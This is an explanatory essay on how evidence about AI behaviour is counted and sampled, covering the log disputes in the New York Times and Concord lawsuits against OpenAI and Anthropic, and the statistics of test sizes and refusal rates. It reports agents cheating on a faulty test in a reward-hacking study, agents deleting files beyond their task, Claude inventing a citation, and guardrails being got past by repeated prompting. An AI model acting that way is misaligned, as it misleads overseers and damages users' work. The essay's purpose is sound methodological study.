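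*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, describes a dispute over whether Rule 901(b)(9) belongs among the authentication rules. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants the provision repealed. He argues that the other examples in Rule 901(b) concern whether a particular item is genuine, while this one concerns whether a system is reliable, which belongs under the stricter Rule 702. Daniel Capra, the reporter to the committee responsible for the federal evidence rules, agreed in October 2025 that the provision confuses authenticity with reliability. He advised against repeal because courts might need it for simple machines such as electric scales. The committee called the provision "an odd fit" but left it unchanged. The committee's draft Rule 707 would override the provision for the AI evidence that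 the draft covers, but it can't take effect before December 2029.

The essay tests Capra's worry against 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. In only two did the party offering the evidence rely on Rule 901(b)(9), and almost all the cases involved phones, computers, GPS units and similar electronics rather than scales. This suggests that repeal would disrupt little, although written opinions mostly leave out evidence that nobody contested. The confusion does occur, however. A federal court in Mississippi refused to accept a UPS truck's tracking data on certificates alone because they didn't address the system's accuracy.

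A developer offering transcripts can prepare for either outcome by using one witness or certificate to establish that the file is the harness's log, and another to show that the harness reliably records what the agent does.

### The OpenAI chat logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York in December 2023, and other publishers later joined. The case has turned into a long dispute over the provenance of OpenAI's logs. One disputed question is how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles word for word. Most of the evidence was on OpenAI's servers, and some of it was disappearing because OpenAI routinely deleted chats, including those users had asked it to delete.

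Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused in January to order "wholesale preservation" of the logs, according to Wang's *Order* of May 13, 2025. In May, after the publishers complained again, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. Three days later, in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Wang declined to reconsider.

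The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for a sample of 120 million chats. OpenAI offered 20 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts the total at tens of billions. The two sides then disagreed over whether OpenAI had promised to hand over the whole sample. Wang's *Order* of November 7, 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had taken its sampling method from a music publishers' case against Anthropic, and Wang noted that the court in that case later ordered production of the entire five-million-record sample.

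OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99 percent of the chats had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output. It proposed to search the sample itself and hand over the relevant chats, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. This would have protected users' privacy better, but the publishers couldn't have checked what the search missed. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

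By then OpenAI had delivered a version with more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing on January 15, Wang called the data "unusable", and a week later OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these chats predate a filter OpenAI introduced to block regurgitation, and that Wang put off a decision on sanctions. In the ruling, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Wang also found that the employee who testified for OpenAI "was not sufficiently or properly prepared".

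#### The sanctions motion

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and kept deleting chats after Wang's order of May 2025. They also allege that OpenAI repeatedly told the court it had no tool for searching its logs for their articles, although it had built such tools and used them on tens of millions of chats. No court has ruled on most of these allegations.

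The publishers allege that OpenAI replaced over a million of the chats selected for the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The motion calls each group 5 percent of the sample, but 731,402 is 3.7 percent of 20 million. The publishers also allege that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched live web pages. The collections of 78 million and 10 million logs contain no such chats, so they can't make up the shortage.

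The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose, but to let the publishers use it to show how the product works. They also want a finding, binding on the jury, that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have contained it if OpenAI had produced them properly.

OpenAI replied in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes it calling the motion an "end run around proving their case" and citing the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that the publishers mischaracterize events and object to routine practice. OpenAI had earlier opposed handing over the 78 million logs, arguing that they were unrepresentative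 and came from the same body of chats as the sample.

The sanctions motion was still pending on September 4, when both sides asked for judgment without a trial, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. On November 2, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on those requests, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

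#### What 24 in 20 million means

OpenAI's main figure is the 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation that its expert found in a search of the 20 million chats. The figure appears in OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4. OpenAI repeated it in an October 23 filing, which PayAuthors summarizes in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

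Finding 24 cases in 20 million chats gives a rate of 1.2 per million. The 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average is 15.4 to 35.7 cases in samples of this size, or about 0.8 to 1.8 per million chats. The range is narrow in absolute terms because the sample is so large.

The calculation treats the 20 million chats as an unaltered random sample, and it cannot detect missing or changed records. Twelve more cases among the roughly 1.7 million chats that OpenAI allegedly replaced would have brought the total to 36, just past the top of the interval. That would require regurgitation to be about six times as common in those chats as in the rest. There is no public evidence that it was, but the interval doesn't rule it out. Redaction causes a similar problem, because an exact-match search can miss a copied sentence if a name in it has been redacted. The publishers say the second version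 still hides some of their names and web addresses.

According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found similarly small rates, the highest being 1.1 per million for the Times and the Daily News group. Since the two sides have opposite interests, this agreement is good evidence that OpenAI's expert counted fairly. But both sides could search only the chats OpenAI delivered, so their agreement doesn't show that those were the right chats. The experts' rates also aren't all comparable. The lowest, 0.02 per million for The Intercept, would be less than half a case in 20 million chats, so it must come from a larger pool.

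The extra logs give OpenAI some support. PPC Land reports that experts on both sides had identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million chats, the combined size of the sample and the two additional collections. That is about 0.6 per million, even though most of the chats came from before the filter. If regurgitation had been widespread in ordinary use, the experts should have found more of it, unless it happened mainly when ChatGPT was reading live web pages.

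Both sides also ran their own tests, which avoid the problem of missing logs. The tests show that the models can reproduce text from some articles when testers try to make them, but only the logs can show how often this happened to ordinary users. OpenAI says its expert got no regurgitation in over 68,000 responses to prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles. With prompts designed to force copying, the expert extracted an average of 2.3 percent of the text of 19 articles. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, partly on models and settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users, and by OpenAI's account got partial copies of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works they tried.

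Courts can deal with missing records in ways that scientists cannot. Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a judge finds that a party destroyed electronic evidence to keep its opponent from using it, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party. A judge may also treat a disputed fact as established if a party disobeyed an order to produce evidence. If the publishers get the finding they want, the jury will have to accept that regurgitation was substantial and systematic. The finding would penalize OpenAI for its conduct in the lawsuit, and researchers could not use it to measure how often ChatGPT copies articles.

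## Finding out how many attempts lie behind the examples

Readers can turn OpenAI's 24 regurgitations into a rate because they know that its expert searched 20 million chats. Most examples of a model's behavior are reported without this denominator, the number of attempts they came from. For example, a customer might post a transcript of an agent deleting a folder, or a developer might show one in which the agent asks permission first, without either mentioning any other runs.

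Suppose a tester reports that an agent made one stray deletion. If the tester made three attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agent's deletion rate runs from about 0.8 to 91 percent, which is very wide but excludes a rate of one in a thousand. If the tester made 2,000 attempts, the interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.3 percent, which includes one in a thousand.

The arithmetic is short. If a behavior has probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through k attempts without seeing it is (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

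1 − (1 − p)^k

If a behavior has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 0.3 percent after 3 attempts, 10 percent after 100, 50 percent after 700 and 86 percent after 2,000. A tester who runs an automated script for long enough will probably find an example, and the example alone is almost no evidence of how common the behavior is.

The attempts can be spread across many people. If 2,000 customers each run the agent once, there is the same 86 percent chance that at least one of them will have a deletion to post about. Customers who saw no deletion have no reason to post. The one who posts has hidden nothing, but doesn't know how many runs there were.

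Critics tend to pick failures, while developers tend to pick successes, which are usually easier to find. A developer could collect 40 clean transcripts from about 80 attempts even if the agent went outside its folder in half of its runs.

### Concord v. Anthropic

The music publishers' case from which OpenAI took its sampling method has produced several rulings on this problem. In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had trained its Claude models on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduced the lyrics for users. The publishers' investigators prompted Claude, and the publishers filed some of the results as examples. Anthropic wanted to see the prompts the publishers had left out. It said any argument that lyrics were easy to get would fail if the successes had taken "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts" (quoted in U.S. District Court for the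 Northern District of California, *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions*, 2025).

The obstacle was a rule that protects work product, the material a party prepares for a lawsuit. Protection is strongest for a lawyer's opinions and strategy, which the other side can almost never obtain. In an earlier case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors attached ChatGPT prompts and outputs to their complaint. OpenAI called these results "cherry-picked" and asked for the rest, along with the account settings. A magistrate judge granted the request in June 2024, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking* (2024). The authors had argued that OpenAI could run its own tests. The magistrate judge answered that nobody could recreate the authors' tests without the exact prompts and settings, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) recounts.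 In August the district judge reversed the order, reasoning that prompts written by lawyers reveal how the lawyers think.

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen followed *Tremblay* in May 2025 and treated the music publishers' unused prompts as protected. She saw "at least a limited waiver", because a party that relies on part of its work product can't always keep the rest secret. But she refused Anthropic's request because it covered every prompt the publishers had ever entered, for any purpose, and because it was still unclear how the publishers would try to prove that getting lyrics was easy. She left Anthropic free to make a narrower request. The publishers had by then disclosed about 4,659 records, which could have been nearly all or only a small part of what their investigators tried.

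By October the publishers' plans were clearer. They would argue that Claude's guardrails, the safeguards meant to stop it from reproducing lyrics, had failed when their investigators tested them. Van Keulen now found a narrow waiver. In fairness, she wrote, Anthropic had to be able to show "the number of times its guardrails did not fail", as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II*. The same May order had required Anthropic to produce a random sample of 5 million Claude exchanges from the six months around the start of the lawsuit, and some of these might have come from the investigators. She ordered the publishers to disclose three counts:

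- how many exchanges in the sample came from the publishers or their agents
- how many of those prompts produced song lyrics
- how many triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed to produce lyrics

The first count also helps estimate what ordinary users do, since people searching for lyrics on a publisher's behalf would inflate the rate. Van Keulen did not make the publishers reveal their investigators' account names, because Anthropic could have used the names to find the investigators' prompts. Anthropic probably had most of the exchanges needed for the missing denominator on its own servers, but it did not know which ones they were.

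#### The other 15,000 records

Anthropic had also handed over about 15,000 exchanges that it found by searching the same six months for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the case. It wanted the same three counts for these, but the publishers refused. Both sides gave their reasons in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025).

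The publishers said that they would use this set only for exchanges with other users. They also said that counts from a keyword search would be misleading, and that Anthropic might use those counts to work out the protected prompts. Anthropic replied that it couldn't challenge the publishers' successes without knowing the failures, and that the publishers could explain that the set was not random.

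The publishers were right that the set can't measure how often Claude reproduces lyrics. A search for lines from a song easily finds chats in which Claude printed them, but it can miss chats in which Claude refused and nobody quoted a line. Still, the counts would show how much of the set was the investigators' own work, which matters if anyone presents the set as typical of ordinary use. Van Keulen ordered all three within days, but barred Anthropic from asking witnesses about them in depositions, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

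#### The December order

The publishers then said that an investigator and other witnesses would testify to getting lyrics past the guardrails with prompts that "anyone could do". On December 18, 2025, van Keulen ruled that Anthropic needed the failed prompts to cross-examine these witnesses. Her order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025), required the publishers to produce "all (i.e., negative as well as positive) prompts and outputs" that the witnesses had submitted after the lawsuit began, including prompts that lawyers had drafted for them. *Split decision* supports the ruling and points out that an investigator's success with 1 percent of prompts would be much weaker evidence than success with all of them.

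For the investigation before the lawsuit, Anthropic got only counts. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) explains that the publishers planned to use that investigation mainly to show that getting lyrics was easy and that Anthropic infringed willfully. The distinction makes sense because the ratio of successes to failures is strong evidence of whether something is easy, but someone has to read a prompt to judge whether an ordinary user would have typed it.

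Because the publishers planned to report their successes, van Keulen also repeated that Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator", as quoted by eDiscovery Today. The two sides disagreed about how to classify some outputs, such as lyrics that Claude had made up, so she ordered separate counts of successes, disputed results, refusals and other harmless outputs. Either side could then calculate the success rate under its own definition.

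### When one example is enough

The publishers can reasonably reply that proving something happened doesn't require counting the attempts. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says that Claude gave their investigators exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs in the case when asked for them directly. It argues that a company infringes copyright when it supplies an unauthorized copy to the owner's investigator. If the court accepts that, Claude's refusals don't matter to the basic claim of copying.

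Anthropic answered with a legal argument. In April 2026 it argued that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The court had not ruled by late October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge at a fair use hearing complained of unclear answers about which categories of output were at issue.

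The publishers' reply doesn't extend to claims that the guardrails are ineffective, that anyone could get past them, or that customers did. The court had already made a similar distinction when it dismissed an early version of the claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement. The publishers had alleged that unidentified users might ask Claude for lyrics, and the court found this insufficient to show that any user had infringed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

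Even an existence claim needs a count of attempts if luck or a scoring error could have produced the example. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so one correct answer doesn't show that it knows the subject. Similarly, if a scanning program wrongly reports a deletion in one run out of a thousand, it will probably report at least one deletion over 2,000 runs of an agent that deleted nothing. Neither problem affects the lyrics much, because a model wouldn't produce a whole song by chance and anyone can compare its output with the original.

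### Fixing the denominator in advance

Courts protect failed prompts from disclosure so that lawyers can explore the weak points of a case. If lawyers had to share every failed test with the other side, they might run fewer of them. This reason doesn't apply to researchers, and many fields now expect them to commit to a number of attempts before they start.

In preregistration, researchers file a dated plan stating what they expect, how many runs they will make, what they will measure and how they will analyze the results. Readers can later compare the paper with the plan to see whether the researchers left out an experiment or changed the definition of success. This works only if the researchers report every planned experiment, including those that found nothing.

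*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

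A critic could quote only the 94 percent, while a developer could quote only that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs from the same study and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid gives both figures and also reports changes that made no difference. For example, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater recommended the cheat in the team chat, compared with 54 of 84 without the message.

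Knowing the denominators also makes surprises easier to investigate. In the first round, before any teammate's work was in the record, 133 of 408 team agents (33 percent) cheated, compared with 7 percent of lone agents. A follow-up experiment traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

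Preregistration doesn't prevent selective emphasis. Vaid's abstract reports that 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem. Only the body of the paper reports that in the experiment with networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

A bigger weakness for AI testing is that practice runs are easy to do. A tester can try a thousand prompts overnight, find one that produces the desired behavior, and register that result as a prediction the next morning, whereas a medical researcher can't easily repeat a study on new patients until it works. The registered plan should therefore list any earlier runs.

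### Letting the auditor choose

Auditors choose the sample themselves instead of relying on the client to choose fairly. An auditor checking the coding agent would ask for a numbered list of all 9,000 runs, draw 40 numbers at random, and only then tell the developer which transcripts to hand over. If 5 percent of the runs contain a stray deletion, the 40 transcripts will probably include at least one. A developer choosing its own 40 could easily leave those runs out.

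If the developer can't find a selected transcript, the auditor should find out why before accepting a substitute, because the missing transcripts may be from failed runs. To check that the list of runs is complete, the auditor can compare it with the developer's computing bills. If the list has 9,000 runs but the bills show enough model use for 12,000, someone has to account for the other 3,000.

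### What to demand

Anyone asked to accept a claim based on examples should first ask for a log of every attempt. The tester should number each run as it starts, so that crashed and abandoned runs stay in the count.

The next thing to ask for is the stopping rule, the tester's reason for ending the test when they did. Suppose an agent makes a stray deletion in 10 percent of its runs, and several testers each run it until the first stray deletion, then report a rate of one in however many runs it took. Their reported rates will average about 26 percent, because those who see a deletion in the first or second run report 100 or 50 percent. A developer who checks the results after every run and stops while they still look good will, on average, report too low a rate.

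The log should also cover every prompt, system prompt, setting, tool and scoring rule tried, including those left out of the report. Suppose a developer tests ten system prompts in 40 runs each, and the agent wrongly deletes something in 5 percent of runs whichever prompt it uses. There is about a 75 percent chance that at least one prompt will show no wrongful deletions. The developer can check by running that prompt another 40 times, and the agent will probably delete something wrongly in at least one of those runs.

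Many people with a genuine complaint can't supply any of this. The customer whose folder disappeared was trying to get work done and kept no log. The transcript may still prove the deletion. To learn how often this happens, an investigator can repeat the request in the same configuration, on copies of the folder, for a number of runs fixed in advance. If none of 100 independent runs deletes the folder, the deletion rate under those conditions is probably below 3 percent, which doesn't rule out the deletion the customer reported.

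## Choosing how many runs the claim needs

The 3 percent figure for 100 clean runs comes from a short calculation. Before starting, testers can also do this calculation in reverse to find out how many runs a claim needs.

### When no run fails

For an agent that fails at rate p, the upper bound is the value of p at which n independent runs would all be clean exactly 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

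For large n, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies it to an agent's conversations, credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

For the developer's 40 clean transcripts, the exact bound is 7.2 percent and the rule of three gives 7.5. To go the other way, from a claim to a number of runs, the tester divides the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 1 − p, which is roughly 3/p:

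| Claim: fails in fewer than | Clean runs needed | Failures still possible per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 in 100 | 40 | 72,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1 |

If customers use the agent a million times a day, 30,000 clean runs are compatible with 100 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula to decide when to stop testing and warns against treating an observed rate of zero as proof that the true rate is zero.

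A financial auditor may not consider forty items a small sample. An auditor checking whether managers approved a company's invoices might tolerate a 5 percent error rate, and 59 invoices with no errors are enough to support that limit. The sample can be small because 5 percent is a high tolerance and the auditor has other evidence about the accounts. A buyer who would tolerate only one lost folder in 10,000 tasks needs a sample about 500 times as large.

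An agent can also meet the claim and still fail the test. Suppose its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000. It has a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have an 80 percent chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 134,000.

A developer can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows a failure or two. About 47,400 runs with one failure support the same claim, as do 63,000 with two. But the developer has to choose the length in advance. If it plans 30,000 runs and extends the test to 47,400 only after seeing a failure, the chance of approving an agent that is exactly at the limit rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

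### Measuring a rare rate

A tester who wants to measure a rate, and not just put a limit on it, needs to see some failures. The measured rate varies by chance from one test to the next, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and statisticians call this multiplier z. For rare behaviors, it makes sense to set the margin of error as a fraction of the rate, because a margin of one percentage point is useless when the rate is 0.006 percent. If r is that fraction, the tester needs z√(p(1 − p)/n) to equal r × p. Solving for n gives:

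n = z²(1 − p) / (p·r²)

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of runs required, and testing for a behavior that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The tester also has to guess p, the rate the test is supposed to measure, before starting, because the formula depends on it.

The expected number of events is n × p, so for a rare behavior the formula simplifies to a relative margin of about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events. A sample with 100 events has a relative margin of about 20 percent, whether the tester found them in 10,000 runs or 10 million.

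### How a court settled on 5 million records

The parties in *Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' lawsuit over song lyrics, argued about this formula in the spring of 2025. Searching all six months of Claude records was technically difficult and burdensome, so Magistrate Judge van Keulen's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" instead. The order also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample didn't represent the whole. This rule prevents a party from supplying a sample and then attacking it, though a scientist wouldn't accept it.

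In *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, Chen (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic, pointed out that statisticians normally use "significant" to describe the result of a test, not a sample. Chen took the court's use of the term to mean a sample large enough to estimate how often users asked Claude for lyrics.

Both sides agreed on 95 percent confidence. For the calculation, they also used Anthropic's assumption that 0.006 percent of the records were relevant. They disagreed about the margin of error:

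| | Relative margin | Sample size | Relevant records expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 1 million | 60 |
| Court | 11.3% | 5 million | 300 |
| Publishers | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 |

With Anthropic's numbers, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.99994 / (0.00006 × 0.25²), or 1,024,365 records. With 5 percent in place of 25 percent, it gives 25.6 million, slightly more than the publishers requested. They may have applied the standard correction for sampling from a finite collection, which would explain the difference if the collection held several hundred million records.

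Anthropic argued that a larger sample would cost more to produce and review but add little. It also noted that the publishers had alleged that Claude supplied lyrics on a massive scale, but now wanted a sample suited to extremely rare events. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers replied that no single prevalence fits every question in the case. They also wanted to find unusual records, such as any in which Anthropic's founder had used Claude to look for lyrics.

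Both arguments have some merit. If requests for lyrics were common, they would appear in a sample of a million records. But a type of record that occurs once in a million has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million, and less than a 1 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 5 million.

At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted margins from 5 to 25 percent, and Chen accepted 10 to 50. According to the May order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Van Keulen chose 11.3 percent, which is within both ranges, to balance the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case. The formula gives that margin for exactly 5 million records, so she may have picked the number of records first. She could use statistics to calculate how many records each margin required, but she had to judge how much precision the lawsuit warranted.

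Van Keulen also struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that defended the 25 percent margin. One of its citations had a false title and false authors, which Claude had invented when Anthropic's lawyers used it to format the reference, and the lawyers' manual check missed the errors. Because the link led to a real article, van Keulen found the problem serious, but less so than it first seemed. The paragraph's other two citations were to a plan for a trial on quitting tobacco and a report about a polluted waterway, neither of which is an obvious source for what statisticians "widely accept". The bad citation didn't affect Chen's arithmetic, which anyone can redo. But the choice of margin rested on Chen's judgment, and van Keulen wrote that the episode had damaged the credibility of the whole declaration and influenced her decision.

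The publishers had proposed taking the records from fixed days around the filing of the lawsuit. Chen objected that those days might be full of the publishers' own tests, a problem that no sample size would fix. Van Keulen's order required random selection, with half the records from the 27 days before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it. Each half should contain about 150 relevant records, for a margin of about 16 percent. Because the periods are so unequal, calculating a rate for the full six months requires weighting each half by the number of records in its period.

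### Repeats of the same prompt

All of these formulas apply only to independent runs. Thirty runs of one prompt are usually not independent evidence about other prompts, because a prompt that causes one failure is likely to cause more, and an easy prompt may produce thirty runs without a failure.

The correlation between runs of the same prompt, written ρ (rho), measures how alike they are. At ρ = 0, repeats are as informative as new prompts. At ρ = 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run. If a tester runs each prompt m times, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

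1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. The 1 comes from each run's own variation, and (m − 1)ρ comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 runs. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts 30 times each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 runs carry as much information as about 194 independent ones. The table shows what the same 3,000 runs are worth under other plans:

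| Plan | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, once each | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 prompts, 3 times | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 300 prompts, 10 times | 1,579 | 545 | 300 |
| 100 prompts, 30 times | 769 | 194 | 100 |

Extra repeats soon stop helping. With 100 prompts and ρ = 0.5, even a million repeats of each would give only about as much information as 200 independent runs.

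A tester who sees no failures can't estimate ρ. With 3,000 clean runs on 100 prompts, a cautious tester would assume that runs on the same prompt are perfectly correlated and count only the prompts, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Different prompts can also be correlated, for example if the tester made them all from one template or ran them all on the same codebase.

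How much repeated runs help depends on the claim. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI testing. The report separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (NIST, *New Report*). If a regulator has a list of 100 forbidden requests and the claim is only about those, 30 repeats of each are very useful. If the claim is about forbidden requests in general, the 100 prompts are a sample, and the confidence interval has to be wider. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set even when the evidence doesn't show a difference in the wider population.

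NIST also recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In its example, a group of AI models scored about 83 percent on two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about tables, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On logic problems, they were less consistent on each question, but the questions differed less. Repeating questions would therefore be more useful for the logic problems, and adding new questions would be more useful for the table problems. The statistical models often give narrower intervals than simpler methods, but they require more assumptions about the data.

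### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how unreliable a single sample can be. He gave 876 harmful requests to four small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label varied across the 20 answers for 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model tested.

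For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of the 20 answers for 92.5 percent of requests. Using three answers raised this to 95.1 percent, and using ten raised it to 97.8 percent. Temperature made a large difference. Larsen compared single answers with the majority of the five answers at the same temperature and found 98.7 percent agreement at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because the single answer is one of the five.

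Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable. That is right for claims about particular prompts, such as "it refuses this request", but it is less of a problem for an average. A tester who asks each of 876 prompts once will mislabel some as refused and others as answered, but the overall refusal rate is still an unbiased estimate for those prompts and settings. For a general rate, the budget is better spent on new prompts than on repeated runs because of the design effect.

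The majority label is also the wrong standard for a claim that the model never complies. Under that label, a model that refuses a request 19 times out of 20 counts as refusing it, but a user can ask again. Larsen estimates that in half of the cases where a model complied at least once in the 20 answers, a user would need no more than about two attempts to get it to comply. Some of the label changes came from the labeling model, which occasionally gave identical answers different labels. The study didn't test larger models, so the results may not hold for them.

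Statistical models can make better estimates from a few repeats by using data from other tasks on how success rates vary. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), such a model with 5 trials per task closely matched a reference based on 80.

### Comparing two versions

A developer who claims that a new version deletes fewer files than the old one has to choose how large a difference the test should be able to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of that size. As Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, put it, power analysis controls false negatives. The usual conventions, according to Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*, are a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. With those choices,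 the number of independent runs needed for each version is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the multipliers for the two conventions. Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent takes about 430 runs of each version, a fall from 2 to 1 percent about 2,300, and a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 percent about 23,500. Testers can often use fewer runs if they test both versions on the same tasks and analyze the differences task by task, since hard tasks then affect both versions alike.

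Small comparisons are easy to misread. With 40 runs of each version, a test has only about a 13 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 5 percent, or a rise from 5 to 10. A developer that reports "no significant difference" after 40 runs of each has therefore hardly tested whether the new version is worse. To support "no worse than before", the developer has to say how much worse would still be acceptable. If both versions really fail in 2 percent of runs, a test needs about 2,400 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase of one percentage point.

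Official guidance calls for such calculations but leaves the numbers to testers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of government AI bodies, calls for several trials per question, a power analysis where possible to choose the number of questions, and a statement of uncertainty with the results. It sets no minimum, and it doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what most behavioral claims are about. NIST has drafted a more detailed voluntary guide for automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, and took comments on it until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

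### Estimating failures too rare to count

Three million runs may be practical if each is a short question, but not if each is an agent task that runs overnight. Even a large direct count can be imprecise. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) checks an estimate against a count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.5 to 15.8 failures per 100,000. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failure rates from smaller samples.

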